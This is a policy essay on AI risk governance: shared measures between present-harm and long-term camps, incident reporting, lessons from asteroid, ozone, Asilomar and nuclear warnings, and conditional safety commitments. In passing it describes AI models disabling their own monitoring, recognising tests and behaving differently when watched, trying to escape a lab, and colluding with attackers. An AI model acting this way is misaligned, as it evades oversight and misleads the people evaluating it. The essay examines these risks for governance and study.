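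When work on present harms stalls, long-term concerns are only one of several possible causes. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, concluded that the Senate's nine forums had worked as "a stalling tactic" and diverted momentum for regulation. They blamed a closed, industry-dominated process, not talk of extinction. Problems with technical standards helped delay the EU's rules for hiring software.

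Organisations that work on present harms did not obviously lose funding either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, without saying when they would spend it. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the change in news coverage. It is also unclear how much the recipients would have received if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

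Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" all rose after the spring of 2023. A simple statistical model linked interest in existential risk to fewer searches about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League, but most of its other estimates were close to zero. This is weak evidence about whether long-term concerns compete with present ones, because the release of a new chatbot can increase interest in all AI topics at once.

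The attention of September 2026 was a much larger test, but there is little evidence yet of its effect. Polling from before the resignations showed wide support for rules on present harms. According to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 74 per cent of people agreed that chatbots should be tested for safety before release, including for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts. A poll that repeated these questions after September could show whether support had fallen, but none seems to have appeared. Because of Coxon's warning, several magazines gave the critics space to write about present harms, although the critics had to use some of it to argue about extinction.

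Some organisations that worry about extinction now campaign on present harms. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute launched an advertising campaign aimed at voters in five states where, it said, people already feel AI's economic effects. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) puts the cost at $8 million, more than the institute's first round of safety grants in 2015. This spending suggests that the institute does not see the two concerns as rivals.

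### The case for common measures

In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council took the view that fears of superintelligence should hardly change near-term policy, which was one form of the common-measures claim. Baum proposed another form the same month, as a way to end the quarrel between the two camps. In one example, a military drone built to kill terrorists also kills civilians. In another, a superintelligent system built to trade shares attacks people. Both machines do damage while pursuing some other goal, so research on preventing side effects could help in either case.

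Baum (2018) recommends encouraging AI researchers to care about society by starting with near-term problems, which are more likely to interest them. Some may then become interested in future generations, and the others will still be in the field when today's long-term problems become near-term ones. Writing rules for current AI also creates government jobs for people who understand the technology. These benefits take years to appear, so this part of the argument is weaker for anyone who expects human-level AI by 2028.

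Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that people working on near-term concerns and people working on long-term ones can benefit from each other's work. They suggest that policies and partnerships developed now could strongly affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on immediate problems could use long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency plans.

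People focused on present concerns and those focused on long-term ones still disagree about probabilities, ethics and what counts as evidence. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two camps leave these disagreements unresolved and seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way. Stix and Maas think the approach suits problems that need action before the underlying dispute is likely to be settled.

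People concerned about AI's present harms and people concerned about its long-term risks can support the same policy for different reasons. One person might support limits on AI that manipulates citizens because it violates their privacy and autonomy today. Another might support those limits for fear that a future government could use such tools to entrench its values indefinitely. Stix and Maas also suggest cooperating on military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that people could misuse.

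They support their proposal with three historical cases. They argue that nanotechnology researchers lost a chance to influence policy because a bitter public dispute divided them in the early 2000s. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped to bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. The third case is a 1975 conference on genetic engineering. Three cases cannot show how often unity works, and the superpowers had their own reasons to limit missile defences.

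A newer and more direct test comes from two groups with very different forecasts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors expect AI to transform the world much faster. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

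They published their shared views that November in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They also want governments to employ more people who understand AI, and neither group would let current AI control critical systems.

Some of the forecasts behind this agreement are now outdated. The two groups expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently, but AI has already solved major open problems in mathematics. The *AI 2027* group's timelines have also become much shorter. The agreed policies are less outdated because people proposed them for different reasons and none depended on a particular date.

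CFG's *AI preparedness* also looked for policies of this kind, testing options for Europe against five scenarios and identifying twenty that performed well in all of them. Fist and Khan wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* after AI company employees asked governments in July 2026 to help pace AI development. They think some preparation makes sense despite great uncertainty about how much automated research will speed up AI.

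### Incident reporting for two reasons

Both sides can support a duty to report AI incidents, which would help with present harms. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, repeats their example of a tool from the hospital-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. A single hospital might blame its own patients or staff for these errors, but an office that received reports from fifty hospitals could see that the tool was at fault and warn the rest.

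People worried about human-level AI want the same office for another reason. Suppose a developer finds that a model has disabled part of its own monitoring, and nobody is hurt. If the developer reported this, officials could ask other companies whether their models do it too, before more capable models are in use. The incident would be a useful warning regardless of when human-level AI arrives.

Agreement becomes harder once someone has to write the law.

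| | To reduce present harm | To prevent loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who should report | Hospitals, employers and others who use AI | Mainly developers |
| What they should report | Injuries, wrong decisions and unfair treatment, including many small cases | Deception and attempts to avoid control, even if nobody is hurt |
| Who should see it | The public, especially people affected | Officials first, because details could help attackers |
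| What should follow | Correction, compensation or withdrawal | Checks on similar models before the next release |

An incident-reporting law could serve both present and long-term concerns, with separate forms for harms and near misses and one office to read them. But such a law could also serve only one of the two. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois are mostly about catastrophic incidents, so they would not require a report from a hospital whose sepsis tool fails or a firm whose software rejects older applicants.

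Stix and Maas warn that two groups may agree on a principle so vague that it commits nobody to anything, and then stop discussing what they want. Stix and Maas recommend agreeing on specific policies, such as a certification scheme with named tests. They also accept that such agreements are temporary and may collapse when AI changes, because nobody has worked out in advance where the shared interest ends.

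Agreement doesn't guarantee action either. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, audits or protection for independent safety researchers, although people with opposite views of AI supported all three. The government has since obtained voluntary promises of outside audits. Disagreement between the two camps can't explain the delay on measures they both supported.

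### Where the two horizons pull apart

Some choices require people to decide which harm matters more. Baum gives the example of software that helps judges assess defendants and leads to harsher sentences for Black Americans. This is an urgent injustice to someone concerned with present harms, but it may matter little to a strict longtermist unless its effects last for generations. A foundation with one grant left can't satisfy both, however well policies are designed.

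The sharpest policy conflict is over who may build and release powerful AI. Nonproliferation means limiting who has it, for instance by licensing developers or banning the release of models that anyone can download. Resilience means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, whoever causes it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, arguing that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies. But measures that suit a normal technology, such as support for freely available models, could be disastrous if AI turns out to be uncontrollable.

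Suppose, for illustration, that if AI is normal, the damage is 10 units with restrictions and 2 if we rely on resilience instead. If AI is uncontrollable, the damage is 40 with restrictions and 100 if we rely on resilience. Restrictions then lead to less expected damage whenever the chance of uncontrollable AI is above about 12 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of choosing. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of earlier ones, but there are no comparable cases for an AI catastrophe, and people's guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it was zero all along. The risk from an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 was speculative in this sense, but the risk of nuclear war is not.

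AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war have the same weakness. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. AI Futures Project also compares the argument to the view some people held in early March 2020 that a pandemic was too speculative to plan for because it depended on unproven assumptions about how Covid would spread. Not knowing a probability is a poor reason to treat it as zero, but it doesn't justify choosing a figure such as 12 per cent either, and a small change in that guess could reverse the decision.

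Kapoor and Narayanan developed their case in May 2026 in reply to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects have so far been normal but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary intervention. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that nuclear nonproliferation was very expensive and worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They say AI has no such bottleneck. Since freely available models are only months behind the best ones, they argue, restrictions would gain governments months at most and would have to become ever stricter to keep working.

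They would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA and help schools, hospitals and power companies find and fix flaws in their software. For years, security researchers have had automated tools that find flaws on a superhuman scale, and defenders came to benefit because anyone could use these tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute concedes that the change was painful and that hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. It also considers voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

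This argument is strong when people misuse AI, since a hospital with secure software is safer from any intruder. It is weaker when the AI systems themselves are the danger. AI Futures Project points out that a defender's AI is no protection if it is also misaligned, because it might cooperate with the attacker's. The group doubts that the conflict over openness is as sharp as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, and says few safety organisations want to ban freely available models while leaving large companies alone. It would focus on those companies and on agreements between governments, which it expects to reduce the concentration of power and the risk of losing control.

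AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". One of their disagreements is about when to prepare for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor compare planning for it to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and would wait until more is known. The project replies that even if the problem is decades away, today's children will have to live with it.

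Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their approach will have failed if AI matching top experts at almost everything arrives within a decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself. METR's finding that AI has accelerated research at Anthropic is some evidence of such self-improvement, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory to limit its effects.

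Lawmakers could prepare for that possibility without restricting anyone yet. A law could state what evidence would justify limits on a model, who would decide, and when the limits would end. This would partly answer Kapoor and Narayanan's demand that supporters of intervention say where they would stop. Without such a law, officials are more likely to rely on orders like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, the kind of unilateral action Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to avoid.

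## What other hazards show about the value of advance warning

A warning is useful only if it arrives while people still have time to prepare and changes what somebody does. The history of other hazards gives some idea of how much time people have needed after a warning, and what they have lost by acting on warnings that turned out to be wrong.

### What a warning is worth

The expected value of a warning system over a year is roughly

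*V = p × L − q × C*

where *p* is the chance of a true warning that comes early enough for people to act on it, and *L* is the loss they avert, after subtracting the cost of acting. The chance of a false alarm is *q*, and *C* is what the false alarm costs.

A hypothetical town lies below an old dam that has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year (all the numbers are invented). Sensors would give enough notice to evacuate in three failures out of four, so *p* is 0.015. A timely evacuation saves $40 million. The sensors also have a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a needless evacuation, which costs $1 million. They are therefore worth 0.015 × $40 million − 0.10 × $1 million, or $0.5 million a year.

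If evacuating takes so much longer than the town thought that the sensors give enough notice in only one failure out of ten, *p* falls to 0.002 and the town loses about $20,000 a year on the system, even though the sensors are as accurate as before. The town could recover the lost value by practising evacuations, without changing the sensors.

With these costs, one timely warning saves as much as forty false alarms cost. In practice, people who have experienced several false alarms may stay at home when a warning is real, so *p* tends to fall as *q* rises. The formula also has the weakness that Müller and Spielkamp found in longtermist calculations: if *L* is human extinction, almost any guess at *p* will justify almost any cost.

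### Asteroids

Once astronomers discover an asteroid, they can calculate where it will be decades later, which is why Russell found asteroids a convenient comparison for AI. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and it reached that goal a little late. In 2005 Congress asked for 90 per cent of those over 140 metres by 2020, and NASA missed that target by a wide margin. Tens of thousands of these smaller asteroids exist, each able to devastate a region, and astronomers had found fewer than half of them when Rivkin and Cheng (2023) published *Planetary defense with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission and prospects*. No known asteroid threatens the Earth for at least a century, according to *Successful kinetic impact into an asteroid for planetary defence*, but an undiscovered one might.

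Early warning matters so much because a small push has a large effect if it has years to build up. For asteroids on nearly circular orbits, Wie (2009), in *Astrodynamic Fundamentals for Deflecting Hazardous Near-Earth Objects*, derives the rule

*shift along the orbit ≈ 3 × change in speed × time*

In empty space, the shift would be the change in speed multiplied by time. The factor of three comes from the Sun's gravity. An asteroid that loses a little speed drops into a slightly smaller orbit, completes it sooner, and ends up ahead of where it would have been. The full equation has another term, which oscillates during each orbit. For a push of 1 centimetre per second and a one-year orbit, this term never exceeds about 200 kilometres, so it matters a few months after the push but hardly at all after ten years.

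The table applies the rule, and its last column gives the push that would shift an asteroid by the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres. The Earth's gravity and the angle of approach would change the figures in a real case.

| Years before impact | Shift from a push of 1 cm per second | Push needed to shift by the Earth's radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 km | 6.7 cm per second |
| 10 | 9,500 km | 0.67 cm per second |
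| 25 | 23,700 km | 0.27 cm per second |
| 50 | 47,300 km | 0.13 cm per second |

One way to push an asteroid is to hit it with a spacecraft. The change in speed is then about

*β × (mass of spacecraft / mass of asteroid) × speed of impact*

so a mission that arrives ten years ahead can use a spacecraft a tenth as heavy as one that arrives a year ahead. The factor *β* is greater than 1 if debris flying off the asteroid adds to the push, and before 2022 nobody had measured it on an asteroid.

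NASA's DART spacecraft changed an asteroid's orbit on September 26, 2022, by hitting Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres wide that circles a larger one called Didymos. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 32 minutes, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*. Without the extra push from debris thrown off by the impact, the orbit would have shortened by roughly 7 minutes, according to *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact*. *Momentum transfer from the DART mission kinetic impact on asteroid Dimorphos* puts the change in speed at 2.7 millimetres per second, and *β*, the ratio of the momentum transferred to the asteroid to the spacecraft's own momentum, at about 3.6 if the two asteroids are equally dense.

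That is 0.27 centimetres per second, the figure in the table's 25-year row, so a lone asteroid of the same size given the same push would need about 25 years to shift by the Earth's radius. DART showed that the method works, but a single spacecraft like it would do little against an asteroid due in five years. DART changed the pair's path around the Sun far less, because Didymos is much heavier than the moon that DART hit. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) measures a change of 11.7 micrometres per second, or about 11 kilometres over ten years.

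Engineers are still learning from the test. In November 2026 the European Space Agency's Hera probe photographed the crater on Dimorphos, which ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) describes as the size of a stadium. Scientists had disagreed about whether there would be a crater. Researchers began studying deflection in the early 1990s, and in 2009 Wie still found no consensus on how to do it reliably. The first test came about thirty years after the work began. If astronomers find a dangerous asteroid next year, engineers will already have done that part of the preparation.

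Even with asteroids, acting early has a drawback, because people know less about whether they need to act. *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids* (Greenstreet, 2019) describes simulations of 10,000 asteroids on course to hit the Earth. Ten years' warning could be enough to deflect them. Some needed as little as a twentieth of the push that most did, because they would first pass close to a planet whose gravity would magnify any small change in their path. For the same reason, astronomers would struggle to predict whether these asteroids would hit.

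Apophis, an asteroid discovered in 2004, was a case of this kind. In 2009 astronomers gave it a 1 in 45,000 chance of passing through a region 600 metres wide near the Earth in 2029, which would have put it on course to hit us in 2036. Changing its speed by 0.05 millimetres per second in 2026 would have been enough to prevent that. But sunlight could move Apophis by 20 to 740 kilometres before 2029, far more than the width of the region. More observations later ruled out the collision, so a mission to deflect it would have been wasted. The estimated chance that the asteroid in Narayanan and Kapoor's example would hit the Earth in 2032 peaked at about 3 per cent in February 2025 and fell almost to zero within days. False alarms like these do little harm as long as the first response is to make more observations.

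### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a cycle:

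*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged and able to react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet observed any damage.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, four years after the warning. This was the easy part, because manufacturers had other propellants. World production of CFCs was rising again by the mid-1980s. The danger also seemed to be shrinking. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, and by 1984 it had cut that to between 2 and 4 per cent.

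Then in May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Molina and Rowland's 1974 theory was right about the cause but had not predicted where the worst damage would appear or how fast. The hole over Antarctica depends on reactions in the clouds that form in very cold air.

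Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, 13 years after the warning but only 28 months after the report of the ozone hole. They moved that fast because diplomats had been negotiating since 1982 and had agreed on a general convention two months before the hole became public. This gives some support to waiting for a clear signal about AI, provided that somebody does the equivalent of those negotiations beforehand.

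The protocol at first only halved CFC production, but it required governments to review the limits at least every four years, and they soon agreed to end production almost completely. The World Meteorological Organization's 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so each year of delay before 1987 added to the long-lasting damage.

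### The Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA

Biologists reacted much faster to the possible dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, describes how Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, in 1972. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but Berg decided not to after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns.

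In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a method that made such experiments far easier, and worried colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. A committee under Berg called for a moratorium on some experiments in July 1974, and every laboratory observed it. In February 1975, less than two years after the concerns were raised, scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on safety rules to replace the moratorium. The National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding.

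Grace studied this episode to find out whether early action on AI had any successful precedent. Sceptics thought AI safety work was unpromising because it combined several difficulties. The danger was new and hard to reason about, and few leading scientists were worried. The proposed measures had little other use, researchers would get little feedback on whether the measures were working, and the work was starting at least fifteen years ahead of the danger.

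The biologists of 1975 also faced a fairly new danger that was hard to assess and risky to learn about by trial and error. But leading scientists ran the response, and nobody was planning fifteen years ahead. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Nobody had prepared in advance either, because Boyer's method took the field by surprise. These differences made Asilomar a poor precedent for AI safety in 2015. It is a closer match now for anyone who expects human-level AI within a few years and sees that many leading researchers are worried about it.

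The dangers turned out to be "close to non-existent". That makes Asilomar a false alarm by the formula, though the scientists who urged caution did not necessarily think disaster likely. The precautions delayed research only a little. The moratorium held up three types of experiment for about seven months, and the rules became looser as evidence of safety came in. The meeting also improved safety in laboratories, where newcomers from other fields had been handling microbes in ways that shocked experienced colleagues. Baltimore sees a less obvious drawback in that worry about engineered germs probably drew attention away from natural ones, which he still considers the better weapons. The distraction claim may therefore have been true in this case, although both dangers were serious and neither was far off.

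It is hard to know how well the rules would have worked against a real danger. Scientists developed a weakened strain of *E. coli* that was supposed to die outside the laboratory, but it proved hardier than they thought. Grace also points out that the value of halving the risk of an escape depends on the hazard. If organisms escape about once a month, halving the rate halves the problem when they cause a brief stomach ache, but only delays the disaster by about a month when the first escape would destroy civilisation.

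Self-interest also affected the decisions. Several participants noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. On the last night, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, frightened the meeting with a talk about who would be liable if someone got hurt, and many participants wanted to act before the government did. Those motives helped produce the rules, but they might have led scientists to resist restrictions if the evidence had supported stopping the research altogether.

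### Leó Szilárd and the chain reaction

The physicist Leó Szilárd had years of warning about nuclear weapons but very little success in persuading others. He thought of the chain reaction in 1933, filed a patent on it in 1934, and got the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. In a letter quoted in Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he wrote that he expected most people to think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

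Leading physicists thought his idea unworkable, with good reason. On the blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes the patent as a promising idea surrounded by mistakes. In a chain reaction, each nucleus that absorbs a neutron has to release enough neutrons to set off at least one more nucleus. Szilárd didn't know of any element that would do this, and he based much of his scheme on particles nobody had shown to exist. Fission, the reaction that does work, splits a uranium nucleus in two and was discovered only in December 1938. Someone who spent 1935 devising safeguards for Szilárd's machine would have been guarding against something that could not be built, which is nearsightedness in Ord's sense.

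The early thinking became useful once fission was known, because Szilárd saw what it might mean. On February 2, 1939, within weeks of hearing the news, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to raise the possibility of keeping such results secret. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, answered the same proposal with "Nuts!" As Szilárd remembered it, both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely danger and to Szilárd meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

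Fermi nonetheless agreed to delay publishing, and leading British physicists supported the plan, but Joliot's team in France published its discovery that fission releases neutrons. Szilárd's letter had said that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on anything, and when none came for weeks, the team assumed he had dropped the idea. They then received a telegram asking them to hold back further results. According to Weart, they refused partly because they believed in open science. They also feared that rivals would publish first and that they would then lose funding for research on nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. And they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees with little standing at Columbia.

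According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's case study of Szilárd, the French went on to publish an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which led several governments to start nuclear weapons programmes. Physicists adopted fairly complete self-censorship about a year later. Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have mattered little because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

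Leo Szilard's best-known warning, the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed, may have mattered less than most people think. It led to a small advisory committee, but Wellerstein argued to Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the American bomb programme really began with a 1941 British report, which found that a bomb would be easier to build than the Americans had assumed. The committee's chairman had not passed the report on, so it reached the people who could act on it only when a visitor from Britain brought it to them.

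Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds six cases in which scientists or companies restrained themselves in this way, including Asilomar and the physicists of 1939. Such efforts seem more likely when the field is small, the risk is easy to see, governments threaten to step in, and journals and respected scientists lend support. Berg had most of these advantages in 1974. Szilárd had a small field and some support from journals, but the French might have taken him more seriously if Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them. Many respected AI scientists are worried, but the field is no longer small and its leading companies have far more money at stake than Joliot did.

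### Ignored warnings and false alarms

Governments have often had decades of warning and done little with it. The European Environment Agency collected examples in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume report (2001 and 2013). In 1898, a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm that asbestos dust was doing to workers. Britain regulated the dust in 1931 and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Because the diseases can take decades to appear, the agency expected past exposure to cause between 250,000 and 400,000 more deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years. American health experts publicly warned about leaded petrol in 1925, and the United States fully banned it for cars about seventy years later.

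Both cases had plenty of lead time, but no one had both the power and the incentive to act. An earlier or more accurate warning would not have changed that.

In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner also examine how often people have acted on warnings that were wrong. Of 88 supposed false alarms, they accepted only four as real false alarms. In most of the others the risk was real, scientists were still undecided, or nobody had regulated anything. One of the four was the American response to swine flu in 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a rare paralysis.

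Hansen and Tickner started with cases that somebody had already called false alarms, so their figure of about 5 per cent measures how often that complaint was right, not how often warnings are wrong. To estimate *q*, they would have needed a list of all warnings, including the many that people ignored and forgot. The agency's own examples have the opposite bias, since it chose most of them because the harm turned out to be serious.

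### How far the cases apply to AI

The same problem affects any attempt to learn from famous cases. Suppose people make 100 early attempts to prevent a disaster and 10 succeed. If historians write about every success but only one failure in five, a reader will find 10 successes and 18 failures and put the success rate at 36 per cent instead of 10. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) raises the related question of why there may be few known successes that resemble AI safety work. Such efforts may usually fail, which would be discouraging, or people may rarely have tried them. Four cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

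Hindsight also makes past warnings look clearer than they were. Popular accounts of Szilárd leave out the parts of the patent that were wrong, which makes the physicists who dismissed him look foolish. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", and nobody in 1935 could easily have told which of his ideas were right. People who hear warnings about AI today face much the same difficulty.

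Most of these hazards also stay the same while people prepare for them. An asteroid does not change course because astronomers are watching it, and chlorine reacts with ozone in the same way regardless of any treaty. Nuclear weapons were different, because a warning could reach the people who might build them. Einstein warned Roosevelt in a letter that Germany might make a bomb and suggested that America look into one too, and Szilárd himself went on to help Fermi build the first reactor. A researcher who publishes evidence that some dangerous AI ability is within reach may similarly show competitors what to aim for. Some AI models can already recognise a test, so the hazard itself may also react to the people watching it, and neither asteroids nor ozone loss offers a precedent for that.

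## Warnings from AI systems and the time they leave

When an AI system does something alarming, people often disagree about whether the behavior is a warning. They also disagree about whether clearer warnings will come before serious harm, and how long anyone would then have to act.

### The argument that no alarm will sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubts that any single event will settle whether human-level AI is near. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) discusses a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, presumably because the actors' calm suggested that nothing was wrong.

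Yudkowsky predicted that no event in AI would act as a fire alarm before human-level AI arrived. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. He argues that it gets people out of the building because it creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He expected plenty of signs that human-level AI was coming, but thought people would always be able to argue about what they meant.

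Experts may not be able to give warning either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. At one conference, most of a panel of leading AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

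A MetaFilter reader replied that AI had the opposite problem, since it had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. The reader had a point, but a field that predicts some advances much too early and others much too late is no better at giving warning than one that is always late.

Events since 2017 mostly fit Yudkowsky's prediction. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists abilities that people once thought would signal that human-level AI was imminent, including playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI now has these abilities, but few people took any of them as that signal. Something similar happened with Etzioni's canaries, the milestones he proposed as warnings.

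However, many useful responses do not require common knowledge. California's DMV banned Waymo from freeways without waiting for the public to agree about driverless cars, and a company can stop its own training run. Yudkowsky's argument matters most for measures that disadvantage participants unless others join in, such as a treaty or an industry-wide slowdown.

Others hope that smaller accidents, or "warning shots", will prompt people to act in time, such as an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory. These accidents would help only if they were serious enough to persuade people without being catastrophic, and had the same causes as the later disaster. A system able to recognise a test might also behave well until it could do great damage, in which case the most dangerous systems would cause the fewest small accidents.

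### Acting before the evidence is in

David Collingridge described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. In the early days of the motor car, for instance, a British Royal Commission thought the most serious problem was dust from unpaved roads. By the time people discover the harm, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing policies that people could cheaply reverse and watching for signs of mistakes. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma.

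*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes a related problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective measures that are hard to remove, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and its advisory panel includes nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU.

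Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if a technology changed slowly, but the evidence dilemma is worse when AI improves quickly, because a careful study may describe a model that companies have already replaced. Testing is also becoming less informative. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can behave differently depending on whether they are being tested or in real use.

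Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticise demands for strong evidence before regulation in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose which of their findings to publish, and researchers find it easier to study harms they can measure or have seen before. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s also called for more evidence to delay regulation.

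Casper and colleagues would therefore start with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. An official who doubts that AI is dangerous could also support these rules, because if the danger is small, the evidence would show that.

There is a good case for delaying more detailed requirements. The EU, for example, had to add a different kind of rule to its AI Act once chatbots became popular. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that proposals in 2023 to pause AI made little sense to him because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now calls current models an "almost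 endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

Amodei makes the same point as Ord does about nearsightedness, and it is a reason not to do certain research too early. It is a much weaker reason to delay incident reporting, because researchers can learn from misbehaving models only if somebody notices and records the misbehaviour.

### Commitments that depend on a measurement

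A conditional or "if-then" commitment lets people prepare for a dangerous AI ability without agreeing on when it will arrive. A company or government names the ability, decides how to measure it, and promises to have a particular safeguard in place if a model reaches that level. Someone who thinks the ability is fifty years away can easily accept the promise because they do not expect to have to keep it soon.

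In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" level, OpenAI must also protect against the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

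Such a commitment works only if the test detects the ability and the safeguard can be ready within the lead time. Suppose the threshold is low enough that a model reaching it is *M* months away from being dangerous, at the current rate of progress. If the company tests every *k* months, a model could pass the threshold just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. If the safeguard takes *P* months to prepare, it is sure to be ready in time only when

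*M − k ≥ P*

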